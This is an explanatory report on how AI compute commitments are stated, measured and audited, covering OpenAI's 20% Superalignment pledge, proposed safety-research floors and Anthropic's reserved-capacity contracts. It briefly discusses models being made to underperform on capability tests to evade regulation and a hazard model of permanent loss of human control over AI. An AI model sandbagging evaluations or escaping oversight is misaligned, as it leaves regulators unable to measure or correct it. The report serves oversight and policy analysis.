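# Measuring and auditing compute allocations and reserved-capacity commitments in AI development

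## What compute commitments are and the units they are stated in

A compute commitment is a promise about computing power, or "compute". An AI company may set aside a fifth of its processors for safety research, a cloud provider may agree to hold 10,000 processors for one customer, or a government may limit the operations that a developer can spend on training a model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. They think it suits policy better than the other two because it is physical. Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can notice. The owner of a chip can also deny someone access to it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. They add that compute is easy to measure,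 report and verify.

A compute commitment can be stated in any of seven common units, and almost none of them can be converted into another without an assumption about time, price or speed.

### Chips, speed and work

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly passes data through the parameters and adjusts them. When a customer uses the finished model, a computer passes the request through its parameters. Both processes require huge numbers of multiplications and additions. An AI chip, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium, does many of these calculations at the same time.

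One such sum is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the work it has done is measured in total FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so an A100 running at its peak for a week would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

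Chips are a stock, counted on a given date, while the work they do is a flow that builds up over the hours they run. Two laboratories that each own 20,000 chips on 31 December can have done very different amounts of work that year if one had its chips from January and the other installed them in November.

### One promise in seven units

Take, as a running example, a laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia H100s. It promises 20,000 of them to a research team for three years, at a market price of $2 per GPU-hour (one chip held for one hour). A year has 8,760 hours, which gives 175.2 million GPU-hours, worth $350.4 million. To get from hours to operations, the example assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, and a utilisation of 40%, meaning that the team's programs reach 40% of that peak on average:

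989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds × 175.2 million GPU-hours ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year

| Unit | What it counts | The promise in that unit |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Processors on a given date | 20,000 H100s |
| GPU-hours | Chips multiplied by the hours someone holds them, busy or not | 175.2 million a year |
| Operations (FLOP) | Arithmetic performed | About 2.5 × 10^26 a year |
| H100-equivalents | Capacity of a mixed fleet, with each chip weighted against the H100 | 20,000 |
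| Megawatts | Electrical power that the equipment can draw | About 29 |
| Dollars | Cost of the hours at some price | $350.4 million a year |
| Percentage | Share of some total | 20% |

A count of chips leaves out their type and location. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts their capacity as equivalent to only 470,000 H100s. Location matters because communication over distance reduces efficiency. Developers usually keep the chips for a large training run close together, so 20,000 chips in twenty buildings are less useful to some teams than 20,000 in one.

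GPU-hours also account for time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want every AI company to keep a log with GPU-hours as its basic entry. But an hour in which a program has crashed counts the same as an hour of training. An hour on an old chip also counts the same as an hour on a new one, unless the log records the chip type, as theirs does.

Operations measure computing work most directly, but they are also the hardest unit to measure, and Heim and Koessler point out that no standard method exists for counting them. The count depends partly on numerical precision. An H100 has a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit peak, so the same chip can perform twice as many operations in an hour at the lower precision. The estimate also depends on utilisation. At 30% instead of 40%, the team's yearly total falls from 2.5 × 10^26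 to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. A yearly total in FLOP also leaves out timing, which matters to a team that needs all its chips in the same month.

The H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up different kinds of chips. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the inputs to AI, divides each chip's rated 8-bit speed by that of the H100, so one GB200, a newer Nvidia chip, counts as 2.53 H100s. The ratio leaves out memory, networking and software, and it would be different at another numerical precision.

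Data-centre builders and AI companies often state capacity in megawatts. The 29 megawatts in the table are based on Epoch AI's estimate of 1,453 watts for an H100 with its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200 needs 2,090 watts, so the same 29 megawatts would support only about 13,900 GB200s, but these would have the capacity of some 35,000 H100s. Some companies also use "power" to mean the computing equipment alone, while others include the whole building and its cooling. Epoch AI allows for buildings that draw between 1.1 and 1.7 times as much as the equipment inside them. If the 29 megawatts referred to the building, they would support roughly 11,800 to 18,200 H100s.

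Dollars turn into chips by a simple division: yearly spending over the hourly price times 8,760. Everything then hangs on the price. One-year H100 contracts cost $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by a chip-industry research firm. The team's $350.4 million would rent 23,500 H100s for a year at the first price and 17,000 at the second. Nor is there one market price on any given day. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that figure for actual deals in mid-October 2026, against a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. (The $2 in the example is a round number and a little low: SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* has one-year contracts at $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026.)

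A compute commitment stated as a percentage needs to specify the date on which the total is measured. In 2023, OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, so 20% would be about 80,000 on the first date and 340,000 on the second. The commitment also needs to specify which uses of compute the total includes. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026 went to safety work, and that the share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Both percentages are shares of research compute, which excludes the chips that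 serve customers.

Even when a safety commitment is a percentage of a clearly defined total, it may not specify which other uses will lose compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research (work that makes models more capable), safety research and customers. In the model, taking extra safety compute from the customers' share does not change when new capabilities arrive, but taking it from capability research delays them. Two laboratories could therefore announce the same safety share but develop new capabilities at different speeds.

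### Three kinds of commitment

The laboratory's promise to its team is an internal allocation, an organisation's decision about how to use computing power it already controls. The team relies on it mainly to plan experiments, but outsiders have begun to take an interest as well. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three measurements that the company is sharing with the public and governments, and Dean and Larsen want all AI companies to publish theirs, perhaps every two weeks. In their hypothetical figures, a company puts 66% of its compute into capability research if it makes no attempt to slow down, and 20% if it does. The weakness of an internal allocation is that the same managers make the promise, deliver on it and keep the records. They can borrow the team's chips for a busy week without generating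 an invoice.

In a reserved-capacity contract, a provider holds computing power for a customer over a set period at an agreed price, and the customer usually pays whether or not it uses the chips. SemiAnalysis describes a market ranging from hourly rentals to five-year deals, with AI laboratories dominating the longer deals. Those start at around 50 megawatts, or roughly 24,000 chips of a recent Nvidia type. The customer relies on the contract to know what it can train and how many users it can serve. The provider's lenders also rely on it, since cloud companies borrow against these contracts to pay for the hardware. Sometimes a larger cloud company signs as the customer and resells the capacity to the laboratory, which makes the loan safer.

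A FLOP quota is a limit on a number of operations, or an entitlement to them. Limits matter mostly to regulators. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on the developer of a model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, though it does not forbid such training. The research team could pass that threshold 25 times over with one year of its allocation. Regulators rely first on the developer's own count, but Heim and Koessler expect that cloud providers could check it, since they can see how much compute their customers use. An entitlement puts the risk of slow or faulty chips on the provider. If a provider promises a university group 10^22 operations, it has to keep the chips running until it has delivered the total. If it promised GPU-hours instead, the group would bear that risk, because it could get fewer operations from the same number of hours.

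All three can apply to the same machines. The laboratory might rent its 100,000 H100s under a five-year contract, allocate 20,000 of them to the team, and count the team's largest training run against a legal threshold. If the laboratory receives fewer chips than it contracted for, the team's allocation also falls short, even if the laboratory's managers keep their word.

### From money to results

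A budget goes through several conversions before it produces a research finding, and some of its value can be lost at each one. The first is turning money into a contract. In March 2026 that was difficult at almost any price. SemiAnalysis found it nearly impossible to rent H100s or newer chips for any term, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some laboratories were also paying more than 20% in advance, which ties up money before any chips run.

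After a contract is signed, the chips still have to be installed. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. It estimates that about 16 million of these were operating if installation lags sales by one quarter, and 12 million if it lags by two. These figures are rough, but even the higher estimate means a fifth of the hardware was in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished data halls.

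Not all installed chips provide available hours. Some are broken, some are spares, and some are in new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen call all of this idle compute and put it at 7% in their example. Available hours may also go to somebody else. Google expected in 2026 to devote just over half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, leaving the rest for its own researchers and products. Sometimes a company cannot reassign the hours. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers on chips that may add as much as a quarter to OpenAI's own fleet, but OpenAI cannot move those chips to research.

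The number of operations a team gets from its hours depends on utilisation. Chips spend time waiting for data from memory, results from other chips, or an engineer to restart a failed job. The 40% in the example already allows for considerable waiting.

The last step, from operations to useful results, is the least reliable. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so models trained with the same number of operations may not be equally capable. The link is even weaker in safety research. Anthropic cautions, in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some of that research depends more on people than on chips.

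Small losses multiply. The table applies some invented ones to the first year of the laboratory's promise.

| Stage | Loss | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | None | 175.2 million GPU-hours |
| Installed chips | 5,000 of the 20,000 start three months late | 164.3 million GPU-hours |
| Available hours | 7% idle | 152.8 million GPU-hours |
| Assigned hours | 10% lent to another team | 137.5 million GPU-hours |
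| Operations | Utilisation of 30%, not 40% | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, against 2.5 × 10^26 |

### Nominal commitment and usable compute

At the end of that year, the laboratory can still announce that it has assigned 20,000 H100s to the team. This is the nominal commitment, the amount promised in whatever unit the laboratory chose. Usable compute is what the team can put to work after accounting for failures, downtime, chip type and access rules. Here it is 137.5 million GPU-hours, or 78% of the nominal commitment.

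The fall in utilisation is harder to judge. If the team wrote slow code, it had the compute and wasted some of it, so the laboratory is not at fault. If the laboratory gave the team chips with poor connections between them, the loss counts towards the laboratory's shortfall. The operation count is the same in both cases, so anyone judging whether the laboratory kept its promise also needs to know why utilisation fell.

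The gap can widen over time even if nobody takes compute away from the team. Chips may fail more often as they age, and a fixed budget buys fewer chip-hours when rental prices rise. If the laboratory expands to 400,000 H100s, the team keeps all 20,000 of its chips, but its share of the laboratory's compute falls from a fifth to a twentieth.

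## Writing a compute commitment that can be checked

The most argued-over compute commitment so far is one that OpenAI made on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a blog post launching a research team under Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a very large amount of compute. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

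OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work and said it had never received close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's chips came out of the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra capacity between reviews, which OpenAI called "flex" compute, executives routinely refused. The sources were all anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

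According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker article, the team got only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Even 1% may not have broken the promise, because OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources listed the possibilities: 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. The wording allows all of them because it does not distinguish a stock of chips from hours of use. OpenAI could have meant to use a fifth of its chips on the problem for all four years, or to give the problem, over four years, as many hours as a fifth of the chips provide in one year. The table shows the difference for the example laboratory and its 100,000 H100s, in millions of GPU-hours.

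| Reading of "20% over four years" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 175.2 | 175.2 | 175.2 | 175.2 | 700.8 |
| 5% each year | 43.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 175.2 |
| 1%, 2%, 2%, then 15% | 8.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 131.4 | 175.2 |

A commitment of 20% each year would provide twenty times as much compute in the first year as the back-loaded version. If OpenAI meant the back-loaded version, nobody could prove a breach before July 2027.

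In a 2024 letter to a group of US senators, OpenAI wrote that it continued to uphold the commitment, which it had always intended for safety efforts across the company and not for one team. The original post supports both readings. OpenAI announced the team and the compute in the same sentence, and Kahn's sources took the compute to be the team's. But further down, OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute".

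The letter is less convincing about what the compute was for. In 2023 OpenAI promised it to superintelligence alignment, and described that work as an addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. In the letter, OpenAI gave the purpose as "AI safety", which could include those existing efforts, and changed "four years" to "a multi-year period". The senators had also loosened the wording by asking about 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources" without a date. OpenAI did not tell them how much compute it had delivered, so the letter does not show whether it kept its promise.

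### Ten terms

Most of this dispute comes from what OpenAI left out of one sentence. A commitment must include ten terms for an outsider to be able to check it. The table compares OpenAI's wording with a possible version of the example laboratory's promise to its research team.

| Term | OpenAI's wording in 2023 | Possible wording for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | "Compute" | GPU-hours |
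| Base | Compute "secured", with no figure | All AI chips installed and working, owned or rented: 100,000 H100s |
| Date of the base | "To date", so 5 July 2023 | 1 January 2027 |
| Period | Four years, with no yearly amounts | Three years, with at least 43.8 million GPU-hours in each quarter |
| Chip type | Missing | H100s or a newer type, in one connected cluster |
| Priority | Missing | No other team may take the chips without the research team's written consent |
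| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment | A published research programme, with a list of work that does not count |
| Recipient | A new team, and "many teams" | The research team, or a named successor if the laboratory closes it |
| Reporting | Missing | Hours delivered, by chip type, within 30 days of each quarter's end |
| Remedy | Missing | The laboratory repays missing hours in the next quarter, plus a quarter more |

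OpenAI gave a clear date, a fairly clear purpose and the length of the period, but no schedule. It left the base and the recipient ambiguous. "Secured" is especially ambiguous, since a company can sign for chips years before they run. OpenAI also promised "compute", which is hardly a unit, and did not specify chip type, priority, reporting or remedy.

A quarterly minimum is the simplest protection against back-loading. It also lets the team learn of a shortfall after three months, when the laboratory can still correct it. The chip-type term prevents a laboratory from meeting a promise in GPU-hours with its oldest machines, as OpenAI appears to have done, based on the New Yorker's figure, with the little compute it provided.

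Priority is easy to leave out of a commitment because it matters only when chips are scarce. OpenAI's team could ask for flex compute, but its requests did not take priority over a product launch. Under a strict priority rule, chips may stand idle while the team prepares its next experiment. To reduce idle time, the laboratory could lend out those chips, provided that the team can have them back within a day and the borrowed hours are left out of the delivered total.

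The commitment needs to name a successor to the recipient because companies reorganise. OpenAI closed its team less than a year into a four-year commitment, and the team's members moved to other parts of the company. Naming both a team and a purpose is safer than naming only one. Closing the team would end a commitment that names only a team, and a laboratory could meet one that names only a purpose by relabelling work it was already doing.

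A remedy inside a single company is weaker than one in a contract, because no customer can sue. Requiring the company to repay missing hours at least leaves it worse off if it delays than if it delivers. The company can also withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its pledge to stop training a model above a certain capability threshold unless it could be sure of the model's safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* gives as part of the explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A drafter who expects that argument can state in the promise what a competitor would have to do before the company may withdraw, how much notice the company must give, and that it must publish the hours delivered up to that point.

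The verb in a commitment also affects whether it can be checked. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States negotiates agreements with companies to reduce the security risks of foreign investments, and by law those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a negotiator of such agreements applies the same test to a White House accord of September 2026. In that accord, the leaders of six technology companies signed a statement that they "believe each company should implement" certain controls. No evidence could show that a company had broken a "should", so the negotiator would replace it with "will" or "shall". OpenAI's "we are dedicating" was firmer than "should", and the problem with its commitment was in the nouns.

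### Fixed amounts, shares, floors and caps

The example laboratory can promise its team either a fixed 20,000 H100s or 20% of the H100s it has at the time. These are equal when the laboratory has 100,000 chips. The 20% share rises if the laboratory grows, but if the laboratory shrinks to 60,000 chips, the share falls to 12,000 while the fixed amount stays at 20,000. A promise of whichever is greater protects the team in both cases, though few companies are likely to offer it.

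A commitment to a fixed number of chips is much easier to check than a commitment to a share, because an auditor only has to count the team's own chips. To check a share, the auditor also has to know the company's total, and the company has a reason to leave chips out of it. If a company with 100,000 chips promised a team 20% of them, but excluded 20,000 from the total because engineers were still testing them, it could deliver 16,000 and report 20%.

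A compute commitment can set a floor (a minimum) or a cap (a maximum), either as a fixed amount or as a share of compute. A cap on capability research slows that research directly, which a floor on safety research may not do, but the company can use the freed chips for any other purpose or leave them idle. A company gains from labelling other work as safety research under a safety floor, and from labelling capability research as something else under a capability cap.

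Both also need an averaging period. Suppose a rule requires a company to use at least 70% of its compute for customers, averaged over a year. The company could put every chip into training for almost 110 days and still comply, provided it used all its compute for customers the rest of the year. A monthly average would limit this to nine days a month.

### A safety floor that depends on publication

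The most developed proposal for floors is *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative ideas that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in August 2026 after about a week's work. One of its options would require each leading AI company to use at least 70% of its compute for external inference (running finished models for customers) and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. A company could also meet the safety floor by donating compute to outside non-profits. The example laboratory would have 70,000 H100s serving customers, 25,000 doing published safety research, and 5,000 left for everything else, so the two floors together would cap capability research at 5% of its compute.

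The publication requirement is there because the AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capability research. The company knows far more about its experiments than the regulator does, and most research probably mixes the two kinds. Requiring publication mostly spares the regulator from having to distinguish them, because a company that used its safety compute to make its models more capable would pay for the chips and then share the results with every competitor. An auditor would only need to check that the company had published the work.

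The group admits that publication may make the safety research worse. Researchers learn most about a company's best models by working with its own code and algorithms, but the company won't want to use these in experiments that it has to publish. So the group suggests starting with a floor of about 5%, which would do little harm even if the company effectively used all of it for capability research. The company would publish all results and most code, with agreed exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further exceptions, and the auditors would see the full records and make sure that any advance in capability was published. The floor would rise to 25% once the arrangement produced useful safety work without much capability progress. If publication proved too damaging, the group sees a competitive fallback in which auditors judge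 the purpose of the research themselves and estimate how much its by-products would improve the company's models.

The 70% floor also has a loophole. A company could sell computing time to a partner that uses the models to generate training data and then sells the data back. This would count as external inference, so the group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. It thinks whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the allocations if penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors who work inside the companies with a privileged employee's access.

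Even with good enforcement, a constant percentage causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have the extra time later, when the risks are greater and AI systems could help with the safety research. It therefore suggests that the government measure the capability of each company's models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the floors accordingly. The measure could be something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's general ability. Companies would then have a reason to make their models underperform on the tests, but the group expects auditors to be able to detect this.

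Of the ten terms, the proposal covers purpose and reporting well. It doesn't specify a unit or an averaging period, and no one could enforce a percentage without both.

### Who gives up the compute

A safety floor does not specify whether the compute should come from customers or capability research. Gan's model quantifies that choice. It covers the period from the first AI that can fully automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The laboratory starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

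In the model, the speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets. Halving its share therefore cuts its speed by 29%, but this delays the endpoint by only 4.1 months because the laboratory's total compute keeps growing. The same formula gives a rough estimate that the AI Futures Project's floors would delay the endpoint by about ten months. This estimate uses an effective capability share of 10%, which includes the group's assumption that published safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute.

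Gan defines catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The risk builds up each month as a quantity called hazard. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, half of the hazard comes from time spent with dangerous models and half from training more capable ones. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later hazard. It also has diminishing returns, and half of the initial learning needs no dedicated compute, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

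A regulator in the model tries to minimise hazard under two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance in capability may come more than a year late. If the regulator takes compute only from customers, at a constant rate, the safety share can rise from 5% to 14.8%. The regulator does better by providing more of the safety compute early, because early knowledge reduces the risk for longer. With that timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the full-speed probability is 25% instead, it falls to 14%.

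These results come from a model, not measurements. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example and stressed its uncertainty. Gan chose the strength of safety research to fit another of the group's judgments, that risk could fall to 40%. The extra safety compute removes about half of the hazard in both cases, with H falling from 1.39 to 0.71 in one and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the other. How much that matters depends on the starting risk, which nobody has measured.

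Whether to take safety compute from customers or from capability research depends on how the laboratory can use its capability-research chips after the 18 months, when it no longer needs them for that research. If it can move all of them to customers, the customers' share rises from 45% to 95%. Slowing capability research delays that increase, so customers lose more than they would if the safety compute came directly from their share. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, customers lose little from the delay, and capability research is the better source. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5% of the compute.

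The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the compute, because each cut then causes less delay. Gan argues that one leading laboratory may already be in that position, since at least 73% of its compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. But that 73% would include safety research, so the capability share must be smaller.

The timing result is probably more useful to a drafter than the exact threshold. It counts against the back-loaded reading of OpenAI's promise, under which the total is the same as 5% a year but most of the compute comes at the end. Gan's model also assumes that the regulator can observe every use of compute and enforce the allocation, and that the laboratory has no aims of its own. Real commitments rarely meet these conditions. Without terms for reporting and remedy, a laboratory could announce a 15%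 safety share and deliver much less.

### Agreements between competitors

A company that gives up compute for safety may fall behind one that does not, which was Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its pledge. Competitors could respond by jointly promising the same shares of compute, but that could break US antitrust law. Holland & Knight, a law firm, examined the question after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI companies to coordinate on slowing down.

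The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, including price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. They judge agreements that are part of a legitimate collaboration by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The firm warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a restriction on output, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to make it lawful. Existing exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give only partial protection.

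Holland & Knight say a court would view a promise to slow capability development collectively very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. By that logic, a shared 20% floor for safety research should be easier to defend than a shared 5% cap on capability research. The AI Futures Project's two floors would be an awkward case if companies adopted them by agreement, since together they amount to the cap. The group mostly assumes that the federal government would impose them, in which case the companies would not need an agreement. Amodei also expects that some kinds of coordination will need the government to mediate or to waive antitrust rules.

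## Reading a reserved-capacity contract

A laboratory can allocate only the compute that it owns or that its suppliers deliver. Outsiders rarely see the contracts with those suppliers, but Anthropic had to describe its own in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists nine compute deals from the prospectus and puts their total at between $782 billion and $807 billion. That total combines deals in which Anthropic gets a particular type of chip with deals in which it has only agreed to spend money.

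### What the customer has reserved

Cloud providers use words like "reserved" and "committed" to mean different things: particular chips, an amount of processing, a lower price, or an obligation to spend.

The simplest product is a capacity reservation, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell. The provider holds a stated number of machines of a stated type, usually until the customer cancels. The customer pays the hourly rate from the start, even for hours when it runs nothing.

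A short-term capacity block has a fixed start and end. With Amazon's Capacity Blocks or Google's calendar-mode reservations, a customer can book AI chips for days or months, which suits a team with one large experiment. The customer loses access to the chips when the block ends, even if the experiment is unfinished.

A committed-spend discount is much weaker. The customer promises to spend a certain amount per hour for one or three years, and the provider lowers the price in return. Amazon and Microsoft call this a savings plan. A savings plan doesn't reserve any machines, so a customer can have a large discount and still find that no chips are free. The example laboratory could commit $350.4 million a year this way, the price of its team's 20,000 H100s, without reserving any of them.

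Provisioned throughput is for customers who use a provider's finished models. They reserve a rate of work, often expressed in tokens (fragments of words) per minute, and the provider decides which chips to use. This is enough for a company running a chatbot, but a safety team can't use it to train its own model.

Most of the largest contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in an earlier draft quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Its agreement with Amazon, for at least $110 billion by April 2036, has similar terms. Anthropic does not break down the Amazon sum by chip type, so outsiders cannot convert it into capacity.

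A take-or-pay clause determines who pays for idle chips, but not which chips the customer gets. The contract may list the hardware in detail or leave it unspecified.

### The clauses that decide what arrives

The table shows eight of the nine deals on Tom's Hardware's list. The ninth is a group of later TPU deliveries whose exit terms Anthropic did not state. Broadcom produces Google's TPUs, Nscale and Lambda are smaller cloud companies, and SpaceX is Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI and its data centres. A "material breach" is a serious failure by the supplier, and it counts here only if the supplier doesn't fix it.

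| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, leased | About $161.2 billion | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | Material breach |
| Amazon | Several types, including Trainium | At least $110 billion | Material breach |
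| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | Material breach, or for batches not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Up to $44.6 billion | Missed delivery or availability targets, or material breach |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Missed delivery dates or material breach; $34.9 billion also depends on a building |
| AMD | AMD MI450 | Expected to exceed $20 billion | Material breach |

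The words in front of each amount matter as much as the number. "At least" marks a minimum that Anthropic owes, and "up to" marks a maximum that it may never reach. The same applies to chip counts. AP's *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025) reported Anthropic's October 2025 announcement of access to "up to 1 million" of Google's chips, but a much smaller delivery would also fit that description.

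**Start date and ramp.** Large clusters arrive in batches, and the contract has to specify what happens if a batch is late. In June 2026 SpaceX disclosed that it would rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. Google would pay a lower fee while SpaceX was adding capacity. SpaceX had until 30 September to deliver, plus a month's grace according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). If it failed, Google could end the contract. Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Secures Multi-Year $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google* adds that Google could instead accept fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee.

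Some of these contracts are signed before the provider has secured a lease on the data centre it needs. In Lambda's deal, either side can cancel 85% of the contract if Lambda does not secure the lease in time.

**Chip model and substitution.** The reported terms of the Google contract give the number of GPUs but not the model. The Straits Times assumed Nvidia H200s when it estimated that the GPUs would need well over 100 megawatts. But the fee works out at about $11.50 per GPU-hour, roughly five times the price SemiAnalysis found for one-year H100 contracts in March 2026. The fee also covers other processors and memory, but a gap that large suggests much newer chips or a very high premium. For SpaceX's deal with the start-up Reflection AI, IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* gives the model, Nvidia's GB300, and a fee of $150 million a month, but not the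 number of chips.

Suppliers want the right to substitute newer hardware, which often benefits customers. The contract has to define what counts as equivalent. By Epoch AI's conversion, about 7,900 GB200s have the same capacity as 20,000 H100s, but a team that planned to run 20,000 small experiments at once might prefer the older chips.

The customer can specify how the chips are networked and what storage supplies them with data, and can refuse to pay until the whole cluster passes a test. Nscale, for example, bills Anthropic only as it delivers capacity and Anthropic accepts it.

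**Availability and service credits.** The provider usually guarantees that the chips will work for a certain share of the hours. If it falls short, the customer gets a service credit, which reduces a later bill. A month of 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $29.2 million, so a 10% credit would be worth $2.9 million. The credit may compensate the laboratory fairly, but it does not give the research team its hours back, so a drafter who cares about the team should ask for replacement hours.

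The guarantee also depends on whether the provider counts working chips or intact servers. H100 servers usually hold eight chips, and one broken chip can put the whole server out of use. If 100 of the 20,000 chips fail, each in a different server, 99.5% of the chips still work but only 96% of the servers are intact.

Providers often exclude planned maintenance when they calculate availability. Eight hours of maintenance a month would remove 1.1% of a team's reserved hours without lowering the reported availability.

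A minimum spend does not protect the customer if the supplier can raise the hourly rate. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might curtail, reprice or terminate its compute.

A customer that has to pay for capacity it no longer needs will want to resell it. Many suppliers restrict resale because the customer would be competing with them. Resale also matters to an auditor, because a laboratory could include chips in its total while another company uses them.

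### Termination and the reported reclaim clause

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Soon afterwards *Anthropic's compute week*, a post on the blog sensemaker, described an unusual clause in the agreement. According to the post, Musk had claimed on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

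Neither company's filings, as quoted and reported, include the condition about harm that Musk reportedly described. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026, and either party could terminate on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the same terms, also without a condition about harm. A prospectus only summarises a contract, so the clause may exist, but the evidence for it so far is Musk's reported remark.

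SpaceX will soon be able to end the agreements for any reason with 90 days' notice, so it has little need for a harm clause. Such a clause would help only if it let SpaceX act before that right begins or with less than 90 days' notice.

The notice right matters far more, and SpaceX's prospectus left out part of it. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* quotes Musk describing the deal as "a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day cancellation notice thereafter". The monthly payments of $1.25 billion add up to about $45 billion by May 2029, but by Musk's account only about the first nine months were firm, which comes to at most $11.25 billion.

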